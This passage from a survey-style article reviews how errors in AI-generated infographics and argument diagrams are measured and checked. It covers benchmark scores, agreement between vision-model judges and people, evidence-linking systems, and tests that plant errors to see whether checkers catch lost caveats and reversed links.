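| Bars, points and other data marks | 35% | 87% | 87% |
| Notes and number labels | 40% | 93% | 94% |
| Axes | 40% | 93% | 98% |
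| Legend | 46% | 96% | 95% |
| Chart type | 49% | 92% | 93% |
| Title | 54% | 98% | 99% |
| Decoration | 66% | 94% | 95% |

GPT-Image-2 matches or beats Nano Banana Pro in most categories but is much worse at making sizes, colours and positions fit the data. Every chart has a question about this, so a model that fails 39 percent of these questions can't get many more than 61 percent of its infographics entirely right. These errors can also mislead readers, as the experiments with distorted charts showed.

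As in the flowchart study, a single error, however trivial, fails the whole infographic. A missing cartoon robot counts as much as a missing country, so some of Nano Banana Pro's failures may be harmless.

### Comparing the automatic answers with people's

Three computer science students answered the same kind of questions about generated infographics. Tang and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 25 and found a correlation of 0.90 between the average automatic score and the average human score. Gemini's averages are therefore reliable enough to compare models, but its individual answers may still be wrong, because a wrong yes and a wrong no cancel out in an average.

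The disagreement rates are more useful for checking a single infographic. Gemini disagreed with people on 2.5 percent of questions about titles and about missing or extra data, but on 12 percent of questions about whether sizes, colours and positions matched the data. In that category, it mostly passed pictures that people had failed, so the scores there are probably too high.

If the vision model answers 3 percent of questions wrongly and its errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake on 24 percent of infographics with nine questions each. A person should recheck the answers before rejecting an infographic, and also recheck passing answers to the questions the model most often gets wrong.

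The choice of vision model affects the scores more than the ranking. Gemini scored Seedream 4.5 at 62 percent on a sample of 30 prompts, while GLM-4.5V scored it at 73 percent. But the rankings by three vision models from different companies were nearly identical, with correlations of at least 0.95.

### Tying each claim to its evidence

A list of questions can reveal an error without showing where it came from. *INFOAGENT* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks sources by dividing the evidence into short passages and linking every factual claim to at least one of them. It leaves out any claim it can't link to a passage.

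An image model then draws the background and illustrations, while a program adds the exact words, numbers, charts and arrows as SVG. The system records where each claim ends up in the picture, checks it against its passage, and marks it as passed, failed or unknown. When something fails, the system tries to repair the smallest part it can, and rejects any repair that breaks an unrelated part that had already passed.

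On 120 infographics that needed repairs, this changed 12 percent of the picture on average and introduced new errors in 3 percent of cases. Regenerating the whole picture changed 67 percent of it and introduced new errors in 10 percent of cases.

On IGenBench, InfoAgent passed 93 percent of the questions and got 59 percent of infographics entirely right. Without repairs, the figures were 88 and 45 percent. Its lead over Nano Banana Pro is less certain, because the two scores come from different studies, which also gave different scores to the older model Qwen-Image. It passed 36 percent of the questions in Tang and colleagues' test and 43 percent in Li and colleagues'.

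Li and colleagues also wrote their own test, with 200 requests on subjects such as public health and the economy. Each request comes with a set of evidence and a hidden checklist that averages 8.4 requirements. A claim counts as unsupported if the evidence contradicts it or doesn't back it up.

| System | Unsupported claims | Requirements met | Whole checklist passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, request only | 1.63% | 76.7% | 17.5% |
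| Qwen-Image with the evidence | 1.18% | 79.4% | 19.5% |
| Qwen-Image with InfoAgent's plan | 1.02% | 81.0% | 21.5% |
| Gen-Searcher, which searches before drawing | 0.87% | 82.1% | 22.5% |
| Language model writing SVG or HTML | 0.80% | 79.6% | 23.0% |
| GenClaw, which sketches in code first | 0.76% | 81.5% | 25.0% |
| InfoAgent without repairs | 0.89% | 81.9% | 23.5% |
| InfoAgent | 0.57% | 83.5% | 28.5% |

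InfoAgent has the lowest rate of unsupported claims. Surprisingly, though, the evidence supported more than 98 percent of the claims made by Qwen-Image, in the first row, which was not given the evidence. The requests may concern well-known facts, or the judging may have been lenient. Either way, linking claims to evidence could reduce invented claims only slightly in this test.

The other columns show a bigger problem, as InfoAgent failed about one requirement in six even though almost all its claims were supported. Like the claim-counting metrics used on flowcharts, the rate of unsupported claims covers only what is in the picture, so an infographic can score perfectly with very little content.

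The full checklist is a strict standard because it includes minor details. When Li and colleagues counted only the critical facts, wording and connections, 61.5 percent of InfoAgent's infographics passed.

Across 80 requests, adding sources that disagreed or used different definitions raised the rate of unsupported claims from 0.55 to 1.76 percent and lowered the share of infographics that passed the whole checklist from 30 to 20 percent. This matters for diagrams of arguments because arguments often report opposing views.

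### Starting from the picture

A checker can also work in the opposite direction, looking in the source for each claim in the picture. *Faithful Chart Generation for Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) describes such an audit for charts in AI-written research reports. The auditors look for each number in the source supplied with the chart and then, if necessary, on the web. In 863 charts made by the paper's own system, they confirmed 86 percent of the numbers and found fewer than 2 percent to be wrong. They couldn't find the other 12 percent in either place.

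This kind of audit finds inventions that a list of questions doesn't cover because nobody thought to ask about them. But it misses omissions, so checking an infographic properly requires both the audit and the questions.

### Products that turn documents into infographics

Nobody seems to have published a measured error rate for infographics made by Gemini Notebook, the Google tool formerly called NotebookLM. TechRadar's *Nano Banana Pro cast a design spell in NotebookLM* is a reporter's informal trial. Pittwire's *AI-generated ‘podcasts’ are useful but prone to errors, says this Pitt researcher* (2026) covers a geologist's assessment of the tool's podcasts, not its infographics. *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (2026) cites an analysis for the claim that the tool sometimes omits arguments from the source or adds content. It also mentions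 informal reports of crowded infographics with an unclear hierarchy, but gives no figures for either problem.

Nano Banana Pro's IGenBench score is weak evidence of how faithfully the tool's infographics represent a source, even though they launched with that model. IGenBench prompts specify the text, data and layout, so the benchmark tests only whether the model draws them correctly. A tool that starts from a 40-page report also has to select what to include, and it can omit a caveat at that stage.

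In *The problem of weak AI-generated graphical abstracts*, journal editors Sachinidis, Albrecht and Hengstler (2026) write that many of the AI-made summary figures they receive look professional but bury the main message under detail. Such a figure would score well on a list with one question per detail because it includes everything, so at least one question should be whether the author's main point is the most prominent one.

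### Writing questions about an argument

IGenBench checks whether an infographic matches its prompt. If a model wrote the prompt from a report and dropped a caveat, an infographic without the caveat could still get full marks. Writing the questions from the report instead can catch the omission, but only if one of them covers that caveat.

In Li and colleagues' checklist for an infographic about the gut and the brain, one item requires the fact that the gut makes about 90 percent of the body's serotonin. Another forbids suggesting that 90 percent of the brain's serotonin comes from the gut. Without the second item, an infographic could pass by stating the fact correctly, even if it also printed "90%" in large type beside a drawing of a brain.

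For the road-charge passage, three questions about caveats could be:

- Does the infographic say that the survey of commuters covered only the winter?
- Does the infographic say that the city should delay the charge until it has extended the bus services, rather than reject the charge altogether?
- Does the infographic present higher fuel prices as another possible reason why traffic fell in the neighbouring city?

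Suppose the list also has six questions about the title, the main claims and the layout. An infographic that gets those six right but omits all three caveats would score 67 percent on the full list and 100 percent on a list without the caveat questions.

The wording affects what each question can detect. If the first question asked only whether the infographic mentions the survey, it would miss the lost limit. If it asked about the district and the winter together, a "no" wouldn't show which was missing.

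It also helps to include some questions whose right answer is "no", such as "Does the infographic show the charge as the cause of the fall in traffic?" In IGenBench, the right answer is always "yes", so a vision model that answers yes too readily will inflate the score. A person should answer the questions about reasons and causes, or at least check the model's answers. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education*, a review of AI-made medical images, warns that vision models may detect when a picture doesn't match its prompt but can't certify the scientific logic of a pathway.

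## Finding planted errors in argument graphs

A checker that reports no errors in a diagram may have missed some. Researchers can test for this by planting errors in correct diagrams and counting how many the checker catches. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) uses this method to compare a fixed program that applies exact rules with a model reviewer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

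### A program and a model reviewer

The researchers started with 112 short texts that Peldszus and Stede had published with argument graphs. They converted the graphs to a richer format, turning undercuts into exceptions, which are premises that block a step in the reasoning. They then planted one structural defect at a time, producing 404 faulty graphs, and had the model review each graph three times.

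| Planted defect | Faulty graphs | Caught at least once | Caught all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required field missing | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Two items with the same identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| Link to a node that doesn't exist | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Circular support | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The program found all 404 defects, as expected, because its rules define what counts as a defect. The experiment therefore tests the model rather than the program.

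The model did well on faulty graphs but worse on correct ones. It wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 originals, and its verdict on 6.2 percent of the originals changed between identical requests. If 5 of every 100 generated graphs had a structural defect, the model would flag nearly all 5 but also about 9 sound graphs, so roughly two in three of its flags would be false. It also took almost three seconds per graph, compared with about a millisecond for the program.

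Undercuts caused some of the false alarms. The model objected to 13.8 percent of the correct graphs with exceptions and 5.6 percent of those without. Some of these objections came from mistaking a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it, even though the prompt had explained the difference.

The graphs had only three to ten nodes, and models may miss more errors in larger ones. Models also missed more errors in research claims. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), model judges detected about 60 percent of 553 faults planted in such claims, while an exact checker detected all of them.

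A program can check only the rules that someone has written down. When Gemini produced graphs in the new format, it never broke the rules for fields with a fixed list of permitted values. But the field for the type of argument accepted any text, and 24 of the 112 graphs had entries there that aren't argument types, which the program had no list to compare with. Anyone who plans to check diagrams by program should therefore define the permitted link labels first.

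### Five layers of checks

Bąba and Chudziak propose first running the exact checks, which take few resources, and using the less reliable, more resource-intensive ones only for what remains. They tested only part of this proposal.

| Check | What it decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Whether the graph is well formed and each node quotes the source | Tested on four structural defects, but not on false quotations |
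| Solver | Whether the main claim survives the attacks in the graph | Not built |
| Model reviewer | Whether the graph matches the text | Tested only on structural defects |
| Debate between models | Cases where the system is unsure | Tested separately, in an earlier study |
| People | Whatever is still unsettled | Not tested |

So the experiment tested the model on the work the proposal would give to the program, not on the work it would leave to the model.

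The solver would accept every argument that nothing attacks, reject the arguments that these defeat, and repeat until nothing changes. In the road charge passage, the fall in traffic next door (D) counts against delaying the charge (A), and the rise in fuel prices (E) undercuts that step. If a map has both D and E, the solver would accept A. If the model leaves out only E, the solver would reject A and flag the map. If the model leaves out both, the solver would accept A again and miss the error. It would therefore detect a missing reply only if the map includes the objection being answered. It would also flag a faithful map of a text whose author leaves an objection unanswered, so it makes sense that Bąba and Chudziak would send such a map for review rather than reject it.

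The evidence for using a model as the reviewer is discouraging. In *CAF-Gen* (2026), by Bąba and Chudziak, one model enriched the human-made graphs of the student essays and another reviewed the results, for up to five rounds. The reviewer accepted 91 percent of the graphs. Nearly all the original links remained, but about a third of the links in the accepted graphs were not in the human annotation. The researchers looked at ten essays and liked the changes in eight. One change they praise merged "saving some part of your earnings is essential" with "there is no other choice than saving money for some time" and kept only the first. They see no loss of information, but the merge removed the limit "for some time".

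Debate between models helped more when it was limited to uncertain cases in Baba and Chudziak (2026), *From Argument Components to Graphs*. Two models argued for different labels for a pair of statements (support, attack or no link), and a third decided. Debating all 2,407 pairs improved 249 labels and worsened 236. Debating only the 332 pairs where the first model was least sure improved 84 and worsened 48. This selective debate gave an average F1 of 0.585 across the three labels, compared with 0.578 for a stronger model working alone. The researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance, and they chose the cut-off for "unsure" using results on the same essays.

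Passing findings from one layer to the next also carries a risk. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had model judges check whether the documents cited in an answer were still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 faults when given only the documents' texts, but just 1 when given an official record that omitted those faults. A reviewer that receives a graph marked "structurally valid" may similarly check the text less carefully, so it would be worth testing the reviewer with and without the earlier results.

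### A perfect quotation without its caveat

One of the exact rules is that the text of every node must occur in the source. This catches invented statements, but it can't show whether the quotation is fair. Suppose a report contains this:

> The new lighting halved accidents. The trial covered only two streets.

A node that quotes the first sentence passes, even if the second appears nowhere in the diagram. A quotation can also start too late. If an author writes "It is unlikely that the lighting halved accidents", then "the lighting halved accidents" is still an exact match.

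For the first problem, the program could list every source sentence that no node quotes, and a person could check the list for missing caveats. Requiring nodes to quote whole sentences would solve the second. Neither remedy works for diagrams that paraphrase the source, as most generated diagrams do.

*ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also divides the work between a program and models. Ten models mapped the reasoning in the introductions of 70 scientific articles and labelled each step as deduction, induction or abduction (inferring an explanation from what it would explain). A script checked for loops, unattached nodes, invalid labels and graphs without a single endpoint, and sent faulty graphs back to the model. Depending on the model, 53 to 83 percent of graphs needed this repair. Three models then voted on whether each well-formed step's conclusion followed from its premises. The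 researchers report that the vote agreed with human annotators more than 88 percent of the time.

The best model got 41 percent of its steps right, but that score counts badly formed steps as wrong. GPT-4o scored 16 percent overall, although the judges accepted around 60 percent of its well-formed steps. Reporting the two results separately would show whether a model's errors come from its reasoning or its formatting.

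The mechanical check may make maps less faithful. Its repair prompt includes an instruction to connect every isolated node, which carries the same risk of invented links as in Pirozelli and colleagues' system. The judges can also miss errors in a node's label, because they see the source sentence the node cites but not the label. If the sentence is "the coating may slow rust" and the label is "the coating slows rust", the judges won't see that the map has dropped "may".

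### Into logic and back

*ReviewScore*, in which Ryu and colleagues reconstructed criticisms from peer reviews, goes further than checking a graph's shape. Its program works in a loop:

1. A model lists the premises and conclusion of a criticism, adds unstated premises, and translates everything into logical formulas.
2. A solver tests whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are.
3. A model translates the formulas back into prose.
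4. A model judge compares this prose with the original criticism.

If the argument fails either test, the program returns to the first step with an explanation, for up to ten rounds and three on average. When the model reconstructed each criticism without this loop, the annotators' average faithfulness rating fell from 4.5 to 2.9 out of 5, where a 4 means that one or two minor details need changing. The researchers added the solver and the judge together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the translation back into prose contributed.

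The loop needs both tests because an argument can pass one and fail the other. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and faithful if both match the text. One reviewer suggested that the authors could have tried a cheaper method. In the one-step version, the conclusion was that they *should* have tried it. This argument was valid because the model had added a premise to that effect, but it misrepresented the reviewer's suggestion as a demand.

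Another reviewer complained that a paper lacked insights on key questions and named two: whether the model could break unfamiliar problems into the right parts, and what made it combine the partial answers correctly. The one-step version stated both complaints faithfully, but its argument was invalid because it left out an obvious premise connecting them to the conclusion.

The loop's version of the same criticism is valid, and Ryu and colleagues also count it as faithful. But it asserts only the first complaint. The second appears only in a premise about what follows if the paper fails on the first question *or* the second. The proof needed just one complaint, so the argument was valid without the other, and the judge accepted it. An author who read only this version would not know that the reviewer had made the second complaint.

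Some caveats are also hard to express in the formulas. Standard logic has no symbol for "may" or "above all". A hedge is kept only if the model includes it in the wording attached to a symbol, and a list of premises doesn't show which one the author considered most important. The judge then has to notice that something is missing, which is difficult for models.

### The closest tests so far

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a checker notices lost caveats, invented causes, reversed links and demoted main reasons planted in diagrams. Several studies have planted similar errors in other material.

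Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested model judges on notes of medical consultations. They removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then compared the judges' scores for each faulty note and its intact version. Across eight judge setups, the faulty note scored lower 79 to 94 percent of the time when it contained added or altered content, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50 percent. Rewording the prompt and taking several votes didn't produce usable detection.

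Detection improved when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, a method similar to the caveat check for diagrams. The best version still flagged only 37 percent of the notes with omissions, along with 6 percent of the intact ones.

The closest test for lost hedges is *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), by Chen, Chen and colleagues. They made harmless edits to some scientific claims and edits that caused overreach to others, then had seven judges rate them. The judges kept the same verdict after 94.5 percent of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits that caused overreach. They were better at detecting when a claim had been broadened to cover more cases than when it had been made more certain, for example by removing a hedge or condition.

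Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, reversed arrows in pictures of software diagrams, so that one showed a mammal as a kind of elephant. Ten models' average accuracy in reading the arrow's direction fell from 74 to 46 percent, because they often gave the real-world relationship instead of the one drawn. GPT-5.4 scored about 91 percent either way, though it dropped to 86 percent when the diagram had a third box. A weaker model checking an argument map could similarly read a reversed arrow as pointing in the more plausible direction and report no error.

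Planted errors are harder to find in whole research papers. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best automatic reviewer mentioned the planted error in 27 percent of 115 papers. The errors it commonly missed included mistakes about the direction of causation. These systems were writing general reviews, so a checker told to look for such mistakes might do better.

### A planted-error test for faithfulness

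A test for diagrams would begin with maps that two people have compared with the source. Existing reference material isn't safe to use unchecked. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinical notes from public collections and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. The researchers would then make copies of each map and plant one error in each copy. For the road charge passage, the errors could be:

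| Planted error | Change to the correct map | Why exact rules would pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost caveat | Delete C, the winter-only limit | The other nodes still quote the passage |
| Plausible cause | Add a node "road charge" with a link "causes" to D | The words are in the passage, and the label is permitted |
| Reversed link | Make A support F | The graph still has one endpoint, now F, and no loops |
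| Demoted main reason | Move F to a small box in the corner | The graph hasn't changed |

Texts with more hedges would allow a fifth change, such as turning "may reduce" into "reduces". *Tiny Moves* (2026) offers some useful patterns for invented causes. Working in biology, the researchers gave a relation the wrong target, inverted it, or added an irrelevant statement.

People should check every planted error before the test. A deleted caveat may survive in another node, and an invented cause may be one the author did claim. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove all trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks.

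The test also needs maps without errors, some of them with harmless changes such as a mirrored layout or a reworded label. Otherwise a checker that objects to everything would get a perfect score. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three judges on mathematical solutions with planted faulty steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most, 95 percent, but it also rejected 30 percent of the correct steps. o4-mini caught 92 percent and rejected only 10 percent of the correct steps.

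A checker should get credit only if it names the planted error. When Mittal and Arike's judges had to find the faulty step in a whole solution, they reported an error in 88 to 94 percent of cases but picked the right step in only 56 to 68 percent.

With 100 faulty maps of each kind, each detection rate would have a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points. The rates for different errors should stay separate, like the scores in the priority check. People should take the same test. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so a person may find what a model misses.

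The rates would also help to interpret checks of real diagrams. Suppose a checker catches 40 percent of planted lost caveats and then finds 6 genuine ones in a batch of new maps. The batch probably contains about

$$\frac{6}{0.40} = 15,$$

so some 9 are still there. This estimate assumes that the genuine errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. If they are subtler, the true number is higher.
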